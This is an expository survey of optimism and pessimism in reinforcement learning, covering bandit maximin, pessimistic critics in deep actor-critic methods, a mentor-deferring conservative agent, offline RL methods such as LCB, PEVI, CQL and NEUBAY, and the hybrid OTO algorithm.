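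Maximin still allows exploration in some problems. Suppose there is a second unknown arm, and the agent knows that one of the unknown arms succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but not which is which. It can try one of them ten times and switch to the other if it sees fewer than six successes. This earns at least about 82 over 100 rounds whichever arm is good, so maximin prefers it to the known arm's 50. Exploring is better in both worlds the agent considers. The original problem's set includes a world in which exploring only loses reward, and one such world is enough for maximin to reject exploration.

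The statistician Leonard Savage objected that maximin can lead an agent to ignore relevant experiments, no matter how many are run. One response is to minimise the largest possible regret instead. By the same reasoning, ambiguity-averse people should experiment less, and economists have tested this prediction in the laboratory.

### Pessimistic critics in deep reinforcement learning

A version of this problem arose when researchers trained neural networks to control simulated robots. The usual method, *actor-critic* learning, trains two kinds of network together. The critic estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The actor therefore learns to favour actions that the critic overrates as well as those that it rates correctly, and the critic's estimates drift upwards.

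The standard remedy from 2018 onwards was *clipped double Q-learning*, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. If they rate an action at 10 and 14, the algorithm uses 10, which equals their mean (12) minus half their difference (2). The minimum therefore acts as a rough lower confidence bound that uses the critics' disagreement to measure uncertainty. Two widely used algorithms, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), use this method.

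Overestimates may not correct themselves when a critic learns partly from its own estimates of later actions, because the agent may never take some of those actions. An error can therefore spread before any experience corrects it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), underestimation is usually less dangerous in actor-critic learning because it may only slow improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor towards actions that only seem valuable. *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of learning from fixed data, adds that overestimation is harmless for exploration but can make a network's parameters explode and leave the network less able to learn.

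Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, called the drawback of the remedy "pessimistic underexploration". SAC picks actions at random around a mean. If the lower bound has a false peak, the actor moves its mean there and narrows the spread of its actions. It then rarely tries the distant actions that would show the peak to be false. As evidence that this happens, Ciosek and colleagues plot the lower bound for six randomly chosen states from SAC's training on a simulated four-legged robot, and point to one of the six as a clear case. The plots show that underexploration can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

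Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), still trains the critics and the actor on lower bounds, but collects data with a separate exploration policy. This policy shifts the actor's mean in the direction that raises an upper bound, within a limit on how far the two policies may differ. On the Humanoid task, in which a simulated body learns to walk, OAC scored 5,033 ± 147 and SAC 4,586 ± 117 (90% confidence intervals). OAC did somewhat better than SAC on one other task and about the same on another, and the results on a third were too noisy to judge. When Ciosek and colleagues made the exploration policy follow the lower bound instead, the Humanoid score fell and the others changed little. The comparison with SAC does not isolate the effect of optimistic exploration, because the tuned OAC also trained its actor on a much more pessimistic bound than the minimum of two critics.

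Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that no fixed degree of optimism suits every task. In their method, TOP, a bandit algorithm chooses between two settings at the start of each training episode. One subtracts the critics' disagreement from their mean and the other uses the mean as it is, which they count as optimistic because the mean tends to be too high. The bandit's feedback is the change in total reward since the previous episode. TOP also uses critics that predict the whole distribution of returns, so Moskovitz and colleagues tested the switching on its own as well. The table gives average scores over ten runs of a million steps:

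| Task | TD3 | SAC | OAC | TD3 with switching only | TD3 with full TOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,315 | 5,349 | 5,445 | 5,899 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 10,815 | 11,723 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 2,237 | 2,896 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,984 | 4,786 | 4,832 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 3,421 | 4,761 | 6,096 | 6,336 |

Switching alone raised TD3's score by 44% on Ant and 30% on HalfCheetah, but by only 1% on Humanoid and 2% on Hopper. When Moskovitz and colleagues fixed the setting, optimism did better on HalfCheetah and pessimism did better on Hopper, and TOP matched the better of the two on each task. On Ant, the bandit shifted toward pessimism in the first half of training and toward optimism in the second. OAC's lead over SAC on Humanoid was the clearest result of the 2019 paper, but it almost disappeared in these runs, which used OAC's default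 settings.

Later work cast doubt on whether critics need to be pessimistic. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested more than 60 variants of SAC on 14 tasks. Layer normalisation, a general technique that rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. When the networks already used general techniques like this, adding a pessimistic critic often made performance worse. TOP was a partial exception, since it did well on one of the two sets of tasks.

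Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, built an agent on this finding and tested it on 40 tasks. Replacing the minimum of the two critics with their mean was among the changes that helped most. A separate optimistic exploration policy, similar to OAC's, added about 10%, but nothing with the largest critics. Much of the harm from pessimistic critics in these systems may therefore have come from distorted value estimates rather than from a failure to explore.

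Worst-case choice does not always harm learning. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) found that taking the minimum of two critics' estimates did not lower its agent's scores on 20 Atari games. In *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024) set optimism separately for the actor and the critic and found that the best degree depended on the task. Some methods combine optimism and pessimism. The agent in Shahrooei and Baheri's *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) explores with a blend of a pessimistic and an optimistic policy, and the method in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) trains its critics on a mixture of the minimum and maximum estimates.

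### When refusing to explore is the aim

All these designs are meant to correct a lack of exploration, but an agent may have good reason to explore less when some mistakes are irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible, and that nearly all of learning theory explicitly or implicitly assumes it is. One response is to keep optimistic exploration but limit its risks. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) does this by adding a cap on visits to unsafe regions to OAC, which requires someone to define in advance what counts as unsafe.

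In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter designed an agent to avoid disasters nobody thought to specify. The agent uses pessimism to avoid novelty and relies on a mentor, such as a human, to explore.

The agent has a prior over a countable set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. In the two-armed problem, suppose the agent assigns 70% probability to p = 0.9 and 30% to p = 0.1. With β = 0.6 it considers only p = 0.9 and pulls the unknown arm. With β = 0.9 it considers both and stays with the known arm.

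The agent also has beliefs about how the mentor behaves. Before acting, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose. For example, if the agent is sure that the mentor would pull the unknown arm, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, then it draws p = 0.9 with probability 70%, which gives the mentor an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The margin falls below 0.4 a fifth of the time, so the agent defers in 14% of rounds. If the mentor's first pull succeeds, the probability of p = 0.9 rises to about 95%. That exceeds β, so the agent stops considering p = 0.1 and starts to pull the arm itself.

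Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Their safety result is that, for any event in a broad computational class that has never happened before, an agent with β close enough to 1 will probably never cause it to happen for the first time.

The proof uses the self-confirming lower bound as a safeguard. For each event, the agent's hypotheses include a copy of the true world in which all reward stops forever once the event happens. Before the event, the copy and the true world make identical predictions, so no evidence can count against the copy. If β is high enough to keep the copy among the models considered, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another action, or defers if every action has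 a worst-case value of zero.

In their bound, the probability that this protection ever fails is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of the copy. If w is one in a million, getting the failure probability down to 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the probability of the true world and, as long as the event hasn't happened, of its copy in the same proportion.

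The safeguard applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent this pessimistic would not try an unprecedented cure, so anything new has to come from the mentor. The mentor may also cause a disaster, and once an event has happened, the result no longer protects against a repeat.

The agent can still outdo its mentor with familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

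The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. With a rich set of hypotheses, the agent would also need an infeasible amount of computation. The performance guarantees hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the mentor would have to stay available.

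## Why pessimism helps when the data are fixed

A pessimistic agent in the two-armed problem loses reward because it never collects the data that would correct it. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. For example, a hospital might want a treatment policy based on ten years of patient records, without experimenting on new patients. The agent then loses no information by rejecting a treatment, because its decisions don't change the records. Overrating a treatment becomes the greater danger, because no later trial can correct the mistake.

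### How fixed data favour lucky arms

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show the danger with a bandit whose best arm always pays 1/2, while every other arm pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pulls of the best arm and one pull of each of ten others. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten paid 1. If one did, an agent that picks the arm with the highest average in the data will choose it over the best arm because of a single pull, and lose an average of 1/4 per pull.

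Each arm's average reward in the dataset is correct in expectation, but picking the highest average favours arms that got lucky, and luck affects rarely sampled arms the most. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with arms that all have a mean of 0. With 100 arms, each pulled once with Gaussian noise of variance 1, the highest average is about 2.5 in expectation. An agent that expects to earn that much will get 0 on average, whichever arm it picks. Decision analysts call this overestimation the *optimizer's curse*, and it also affects developers who train a language model to score highly under a learned reward model.

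More data on the best arm does not remove the problem. For any dataset size of at least 500 pulls, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a bandit in which the best arm accounts for about 91% of the pulls, yet choosing the arm with the highest average reward gives an expected reward almost 0.3 lower than the best arm's.

In their version of LCB, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty of √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n) from each average, for K arms and n pulls. With eleven arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty reverses the choice:

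| Arm | Pulls | Average | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Lucky arm | 1 | 1.00 | 1.74 | −0.74 |

An inferior arm would need at least ten pulls, all successful, to overtake the best arm. If each pull succeeds with probability 1/4, ten successes in a row happen about once in a million tries.

If each arm's true mean is within that arm's penalty of its observed average, LCB's loss relative to the best arm is at most 2b, where b is the best arm's penalty. The chosen arm's true mean is at least its lower bound. LCB chooses the arm with the highest lower bound, so that bound is at least the best arm's, which is at least the best arm's true mean minus 2b. In the example, 2b is 0.11.

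UCB's guarantee depends on the confidence interval of the arm the agent pulls, which an offline agent cannot narrow. LCB's guarantee depends instead on the best arm's interval, and adding badly sampled arms hardly affects it because the number of arms, K, enters only through its logarithm. The same argument works with any other arm in place of the best one, so LCB does nearly as well as every well-sampled arm.

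### Pessimistic value iteration

When actions lead to new states, one lucky record can distort decisions several steps earlier. Suppose an episode has two steps, with rewards only at the second. The agent first goes left or right, and the dataset contains 1,000 records of each choice. Going left leads to a single action, with an average reward of 0.6. Going right leads to two actions. One has 999 records and an average reward of 0.3, and the other has a single record with a reward of 1, although its true mean is 0.2. Even with 1,000 records of going right, an agent that trusts these averages values that choice at 1, so it goes right and receives 0.2 on average.

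Jin and colleagues address this with *pessimistic value iteration* (PEVI), which works backwards from the last step like UCB-VI but subtracts a penalty instead of adding an exploration bonus:

pessimistic value of a pair = estimated reward + estimated average of the pessimistic value at the next step − penalty,

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling equal to the number of steps left. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest pessimistic value, which then becomes the value of the state.

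The only requirement on the penalty is that, with high probability, it is at least as large as the error in the estimated reward and next-step average for every state–action pair and every step at once. For a finite number of states, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty proportional to H ln(HSA/δ) / √n, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, n the number of records of the pair, and δ the allowed probability that the requirement fails.

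In the two-step example, a penalty of 2/√n is enough to show the effect. The action with one record has a value of 1 − 2 = −1, which the floor raises to 0. The right-hand state is therefore worth 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24, and the left-hand state is worth 0.6 − 0.06 = 0.54. After another penalty of 0.06 for the first step, going left is worth 0.47 and going right 0.17, so the agent goes left.

To explain why this works in general, Jin and colleagues split the loss relative to the optimal policy into three parts:

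loss = overestimates along the agent's own path + underestimates along the optimal policy's path + optimisation error.

Both kinds of error are signed, so an underestimate counts as a negative overestimate. The optimisation error is zero or negative if the agent always takes the action it values most. In the eleven-armed bandit, an agent without a penalty overestimates the lucky arm by 0.75, makes no error about the best arm, and has an optimisation error of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The total is 0.25, which equals the agent's loss per pull.

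Overestimates along the agent's own path are harder to control because the agent chose that path using the same estimates, so it tends to go where they are too high. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*. The optimal policy's path does not depend on the dataset, so the agent's errors along it do not tend to be overestimates for this reason. Jin and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty *intrinsic*.

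The penalty makes every estimate too low, or at worst exact, whenever its condition holds. There are then no overestimates on any path. The price is that each estimate may be too low by up to twice the penalty, which matters only along the optimal policy's path. This gives the main theorem:

loss ≤ 2 × expected sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path.

The agent doesn't need to know that path. Gaps in the dataset's coverage of the rest of the environment, however large, add nothing to the bound. The theorem also holds if the process that collected the data changed its behaviour along the way, provided it acted in the same environment. But if the dataset lacks part of the optimal path, the penalties there are so large that the bound guarantees little or nothing. Jin and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable. When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in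 a known list of d features, PEVI's worst-case loss matches the lowest possible for any algorithm, up to factors that depend on d and H.

### Measuring coverage

*Coverage* is how well a dataset represents the states and actions a given policy would visit. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure it with a *single-policy concentrability coefficient*, C*. For each state–action pair, they divide how often the optimal policy visits the pair by how often the pair appears in the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. If a pair makes up 10% of the optimal policy's visits and 2% of the data, its ratio is 5. If the optimal policy generated the data, C* is 1.

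*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that earlier guarantees used the largest ratio over every possible policy, so they required data about bad policies as well as good ones. In the eleven-armed dataset, the best arm supplies 1,000 of the 1,010 records, so C* is 1.01. But the largest ratio over all policies is 1,010, because one policy always pulls an arm with a single record.

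With N records, LCB's loss relative to the best arm is, with high probability, at most

2√(C* ln(2K/δ) / N).

If C* is 2 or more, no method can improve on this guarantee in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. If C* is below 2, the best arm supplies more than half of the data, and it is better to use a much simpler rule that ignores the rewards and picks the arm with the most records. When the best arm supplies 80% of 100 records, this rule's expected loss is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while LCB's guarantee for two arms with δ = 0.05 only limits the loss to 0.47. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no choice of δ makes LCB optimal in both cases.

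LCB adapts better when the agent sees one of several situations before it acts. With at least two situations, its loss relative to the optimal policy is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

√(S(C* − 1) / N) + S/N,

where S is the number of situations, and this is the best possible rate for every C*. With expert data only the S/N remains, which comes from situations where the dataset never shows the best action. *Imitation learning*, in which an agent copies the expert's actions, has the same rate. One pessimistic rule therefore suits both expert data and mixed data, without knowing which it has.

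For Markov decision processes with discount factor γ, Rashidinejad and colleagues could show only that LCB needs at most on the order of SC* / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²) records to come within ε of the optimal value. Their lower bound has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁵, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. In *Policy Finetuning*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues reached the corresponding lower bound for episodes of H steps, but only when ε is small and the dataset has at least about H⁹SC* records, which is a billion times SC* for ten-step episodes.

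Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed this condition. They proved that pessimistic value iteration needs of order

SC* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

records, up to a logarithmic factor, for every achievable ε, and that no algorithm can do better. Two changes made the difference. Their penalty depends on how much the value of the next state varies, so it is smaller for actions that lead to states of similar value. They also use all the records at every stage of the calculation, where Rashidinejad and colleagues had split them into separate batches.

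Li and colleagues also refine C* by capping the optimal policy's share of visits to any state-action pair at 1/S, where S is the number of states. If the optimal policy spends half its time in one of 100 states, that state needs no more data than if the policy spent 1% of its time there.

The upper and lower bounds grow in the same way but differ greatly in size. With six states, a refined coefficient of 2, γ = 0.9 and a permitted error of 0.2 out of a maximum value of 10, the lower bound implies that about 12 records are too few for reliable success. With the constants that Li and colleagues give, which they call conservative, the upper bound guarantees success only with about 35 trillion records.

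### Is pessimism better than the alternatives?

All these guarantees are useful only if the data include plenty of whatever is best. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, asked what happens without that condition. They fix the number of pulls of each arm, allow any arm to be the best, and consider every rule that ranks arms by

average + α / √n,

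where α may be positive, negative or zero. UCB, LCB and the greedy rule all have this form.

Xiao and colleagues prove that all three rules are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If the least-sampled arm has m pulls, then on some problem every rule's expected loss relative to the best arm is at least of order 1/√m, and any rule with a moderate α comes close to this limit. The least-sampled arm may or may not be the best, and the data are not enough to determine which, so every rule does badly in one case or the other.

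A dataset has two arms. The first has 1,000 records and always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives rewards of 0 or 1 and has only one record, with a reward of 1. Choosing the second arm loses an average of 0.25 per pull if its true mean is 1/4, and refusing it loses the same amount if its true mean is 3/4. A reward of 1 is three times as likely if the mean is 3/4, so an agent that initially considered both means equally likely should choose the second arm, but LCB refuses it.

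This is consistent with the earlier results. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm accounts for at least a fraction 1/C* of the data. An arm that is nearly absent from a large dataset therefore cannot be the best, so ignoring it does no harm. Their case for pessimism depends partly on the assumption that whoever collected the data chose the best action reasonably often.

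The rules can perform very differently on particular problems. LCB does well whenever some good arm has many records. UCB does well when all the arms worse than some good arm have many records, because it can then rule them out. Greedy does well only when both the good arm and all the worse ones have many records. In simulations with 100 arms, LCB was best when the data collector mostly pulled the best or tenth-best arm, and UCB was best when the collector rarely pulled the top arms.

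Xiao and colleagues argue that how often these conditions hold is a reason to favour LCB. Suppose that half of the arms, chosen at random, have a huge number of records and the rest have one each. With two arms, LCB and UCB are equally likely to have the better loss bound. With ten arms, LCB has the better bound at least 99.6% of the time, because UCB's bound is better only if the five heavily sampled arms are the five worst. Simulations of the actual losses show the same trend as the number of arms grows.

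Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule is close to the best on every problem, although UCB can be when the agent collects its own data and the arms are independent. A rule that favours the first arm does better when that arm is best and worse when the second is. A neutral rule is the best compromise between two mirror-image problems, but on each one its loss can be arbitrarily many times that of a rule that favours the better arm. Both losses in this construction shrink exponentially as the data grow, so the unlimited ratio matters less in practice than it might seem.

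LCB wins under another criterion. Xiao and colleagues divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's mean, even when the best arm is known. LCB's ratio is at most of order √(ln N), while the ratios of greedy and UCB can exceed that by any amount. But the division gives extra weight to problems where the best arm has many records, and LCB already does well on those, so the criterion describes what pessimism is good at more than it provides an independent reason to be pessimistic.

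An agent with a prior over the arms' means can handle lucky arms without penalizing uncertainty. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that the greedy policy, which chooses the arm with the highest posterior mean, does at least as well on average under the prior as any other policy, including the pessimistic one. The proof is almost immediate, because the greedy policy takes the highest available expected reward in every situation. If the agent expects rarely tried arms to have means around 1/4, with a prior worth one success and three failures, a single success raises its estimate to only 0.4, and it keeps the known arm. With a uniform prior, the estimate would rise to 0.67, and the agent would switch. The greedy policy's performance therefore depends on how accurate the prior is, whereas LCB's guarantee doesn't require a prior.

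Pessimism is therefore a sound choice when competent people produced the data, when there are many options with few records, or when an unsupported decision would be worse than a missed opportunity. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives medicine as an example of the last case, because an optimistic policy might recommend treatments that look effective in limited data but are unsafe. The textbook position is less qualified. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls optimism counterproductive offline, since an agent that cannot visit uncertain regions gains nothing from overrating them. The agent does gain no information this way, but an unfamiliar action can still be the better one. Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues, in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback in Adversarial MDPs*, regard the debate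 as open and see guarantees under partial coverage as the main theoretical attraction of pessimism.

### From Conservative Q-Learning to methods without a penalty

In a large state space, most state-action pairs never appear in the data, and a neural network estimates their values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the network may assign high values to unfamiliar actions, with no data to correct them, and that taking the maximum over actions then selects these errors.

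Around 2019 and 2020, researchers tried several remedies. Some kept the learned policy close to the one that had produced the data. Others, such as MOPO, learned a model of the environment and subtracted a penalty from its predicted rewards wherever the model was uncertain. *Conservative Q-Learning* (CQL) added a term to the critic's training objective that lowers the values of actions the policy would choose and raises the values of actions in the dataset. *A Tutorial* counts CQL among the best-performing offline algorithms but notes that practical methods of this kind differ from the ones theorists analyse.

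Newer methods outperform both CQL and MOPO. On twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks, CQL averages 61.6 and MOPO 70.3, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. The best conservative method averages 83.6. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, where they question whether a penalty is needed.

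They begin with a bandit much like the two-armed problem. The known arm succeeds half the time, and the dataset contains no pulls of the other arm. With a large enough penalty, the conservative agent always pulls the known arm. Their Bayesian agent trains on many simulated versions of the unknown arm and learns a policy with memory. When they deploy it for 100 rounds, it tries the unknown arm briefly, then keeps whichever arm is better. It does slightly worse than the conservative agent if the unknown arm is poor and much better if it is good.

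This comparison changes the problem as well as the method, because the agent can learn during deployment even though it cannot add to its training data. Information therefore has value again, and the usual objection to worst-case choice applies again. An agent that had to commit to one arm for all 100 rounds could not use what it learned along the way.

The full algorithm, NEUBAY, learns 100 models of the environment and uses one of them for each simulated run. Without a penalty, the critic overrates actions, and NEUBAY reduces this by simulating many more steps than usual. The estimated value of an action is the sum of the simulated rewards plus the critic's estimate for the final state, discounted by γ raised to the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.08 after 256. Long simulations also accumulate errors, so NEUBAY stops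 a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Uncertainty therefore limits how long a simulation runs instead of lowering the value of an action.

NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On the twelve D4RL robot datasets it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. It trailed by more on NeoRL, whose datasets come from less varied behaviour (64.7 against 73.3). The gap was far larger on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze (28.8 against 64.9).

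The results across datasets broadly fit the theory. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. When the data come from a reasonably good policy that hardly varied, it is hard to outperform methods that stay close to the data.

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged. The table gives average scores for different penalty strengths, leaving out Adroit (robot hand) and AntMaze tasks on which NEUBAY scores zero:

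| Datasets | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties clearly hurt on average, but the effect of adding a penalty varied widely. On one medium-quality dataset for a one-legged hopping robot, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings to suit that version.

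They chose those settings by testing policies in the real environment, which is common practice in this field but impossible in a truly offline problem. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar Bayesian method to choose the settings without any new data. It runs each policy in many models drawn from the posterior, takes the median return as an estimate of how the policy will perform, and bases the choice on these estimates.

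Other papers from 2026 disagree about whether pessimism is needed. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* also drops the uncertainty penalty, citing evidence that wider coverage helps policies generalise and that pessimism may therefore hurt. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* is also Bayesian, but treats pessimism as a requirement and gives more weight to models that predict lower values. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that adding a pessimistic component improves several existing offline methods on standard benchmarks. Together with the NEUBAY results, this suggests that an explicit penalty is no longer necessary for good performance but still helps on many datasets.

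How evenly the penalty falls across actions may also matter more than its size. Subtracting 10 from the value of every action changes no decision, but subtracting 1 from only the best action can change which one the agent picks. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove a similar result for problems with a symmetry, such as reaching for a target that may lie in any direction. If the dataset covers some directions better than others, the penalty is uneven, and a mild uneven penalty can generalise worse than a severe one that respects the symmetry. Their experiments with CQL and a related method support adding rotated copies of the data only when extracting the policy from the learned values, rather than throughout training, as is usual.

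The variety of behaviour in the data can matter more than its quality. In *job scheduling*, where an agent decides the order in which machines process tasks, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found that a conservative learner could do better with random schedules than with schedules from good hand-written rules. The rules always make similar choices, so a conservative agent gives low values to many useful alternatives because it has never seen them. Random schedules show what those alternatives lead to. The advantage shrank or reversed when the dataset lacked complete schedules or when the reward did not track the final completion time.

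## Moving from pessimistic training on old data to optimistic learning online

The case for pessimism with fixed data assumes that the agent can never collect more, but few real datasets stay fixed. A hospital that derives a treatment policy from ten years of records will keep treating new patients and adding their results to the records. The agent then has reason to be cautious because it relies on old data, but also reason to explore because it can learn from new patients.

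Sentenac and colleagues study this problem in a bandit. The agent starts with records of earlier pulls, which it did not choose, and then pulls arms for T rounds. Suppose the records contain 1,000 pulls of one arm, with an average reward of 0.5, and none of a second arm. If only one round remains, UCB pulls the second arm and has no chance to use what it learns, while LCB pulls the first arm, which is the safer choice. Over 10,000 rounds, LCB still pulls the first arm every time. If the second arm has a mean of 0.9, LCB earns 4,000 less reward than it would by always pulling the second arm, while UCB tries that arm immediately and keeps pulling it.

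### Two benchmarks

Regret against the best arm does not fully capture this conflict, because by that measure UCB is never worse than LCB in the worst case. In a single round, as in the purely offline case, both rules have a worst-case loss of about 1/√m, where m is the number of records of the least-sampled arm. Over T rounds, LCB can keep losing that much each round, for a total of T/√m. With K arms, UCB's regret grows only as √(KT) once the new data outnumber the old.

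Sentenac and colleagues therefore add a second benchmark, the *logging policy*, which picks each arm as often as it appears in the data. A hospital replacing its current practice will want to know that the new policy is not much worse. If one arm has 1,000 records and another has 10, UCB can lose on the order of 0.3 relative to the logging policy in a single round, and LCB only about 0.03. When all the records come from one arm, LCB keeps pulling that arm and loses nothing relative to the logging policy. UCB's worst-case loss is at least √(KT)/10 until the number of rounds exceeds K times the number of records.

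Which rule is better depends on the dataset and the horizon. UCB does at least as well as LCB on both benchmarks when the records are spread evenly over the arms, or when the horizon is much longer than the dataset. LCB does better, measured against the logging policy, when the data are uneven and the horizon is short.

### A budget for exploration

Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm, OTO, that chooses between UCB's arm and LCB's arm in every round. It first computes the average width of the arms' confidence intervals in the old data, weighted by the number of records:

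β = √(2 ln(K/δ)) × (sum of √mᵢ over the arms) / (total number of records),

where mᵢ is the number of records of arm i. It then sets a floor, γ, equal to the highest lower bound in the old data minus αβ. The user chooses α, and a larger α allows more exploration. In each round the algorithm adds up three amounts:

- for every exploratory pull so far, the current lower bound of the arm it pulled, minus γ,
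- the lower bound of the arm that UCB would pull now, minus γ,
- αβ for every past round in which it followed LCB and for every round still to come.

OTO pulls UCB's arm if the total is positive and LCB's arm otherwise. For each arm, it uses the highest lower bound it has computed so far, so the bound never falls.

This example uses the dataset with 1,000 records of the first arm and none of the second, with α = 0.2 and δ = 1/T², as in one set of the OTO experiments. The second arm's lower bound starts at 0 because rewards cannot be negative. With 100 rounds to go, γ is 0.40 and αβ is 0.028, so the initial allowance is 2.8. Each pull of the second arm uses 0.43 of it, so the allowance covers six pulls. If all six succeed, the arm's lower bound rises enough for OTO to continue. If any fail, OTO returns to the first arm permanently. This happens 47% of the time when the second arm's success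 probability is 0.9, so the algorithm is still very cautious over 100 rounds.

With 1,000 rounds, the allowance covers 82 pulls. If the second arm's success probability is 0.9, its lower bound passes the floor after about 27 pulls, and every later pull adds to the budget. If the probability is 0.1, UCB stops pulling the arm after about 35 pulls, for a total loss of about 14. The budget does not run out in either case, so OTO behaves just like UCB.

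If the horizon is unknown, OTO starts with a guess of two rounds and doubles it whenever the number of rounds exceeds the guess. Each doubling allows a little more exploration.

### How close OTO comes to the better rule

The guarantee against the logging policy follows from the way OTO builds the budget. LCB's arm has the highest lower bound, which is at least the average lower bound over the records, and that average is within β of the logging policy's mean reward. Each LCB round therefore loses at most β. The exploratory rounds can fall below the floor only by as much as the budget permits. With a known horizon, and as long as the confidence bounds hold, the regret against the logging policy after t rounds is at most

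t × (1 + α) × β,

where LCB's own bound is about tβ. Against the best arm, OTO's regret is at most a bound similar to UCB's plus

12K ln(K/δ) / (αβ),

which grows only logarithmically with the horizon. This extra term is the price of the budget. In this sense OTO nearly matches the better of the two rules at every time, although α determines which of them it matches more closely. When the data are very uneven, α = 1 keeps the guarantee against the logging policy close to LCB's, and α = √K keeps the guarantee against the best arm close to UCB's, but no single value does both.

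The constants make the second guarantee weak at moderate horizons. In the two-armed example with 1,000 rounds, the extra term is about 10,000, which is more than the agent could lose. With a million rounds, the term is about 14,300, while an agent that never tries the second arm would lose 400,000 if that arm's mean is 0.9.

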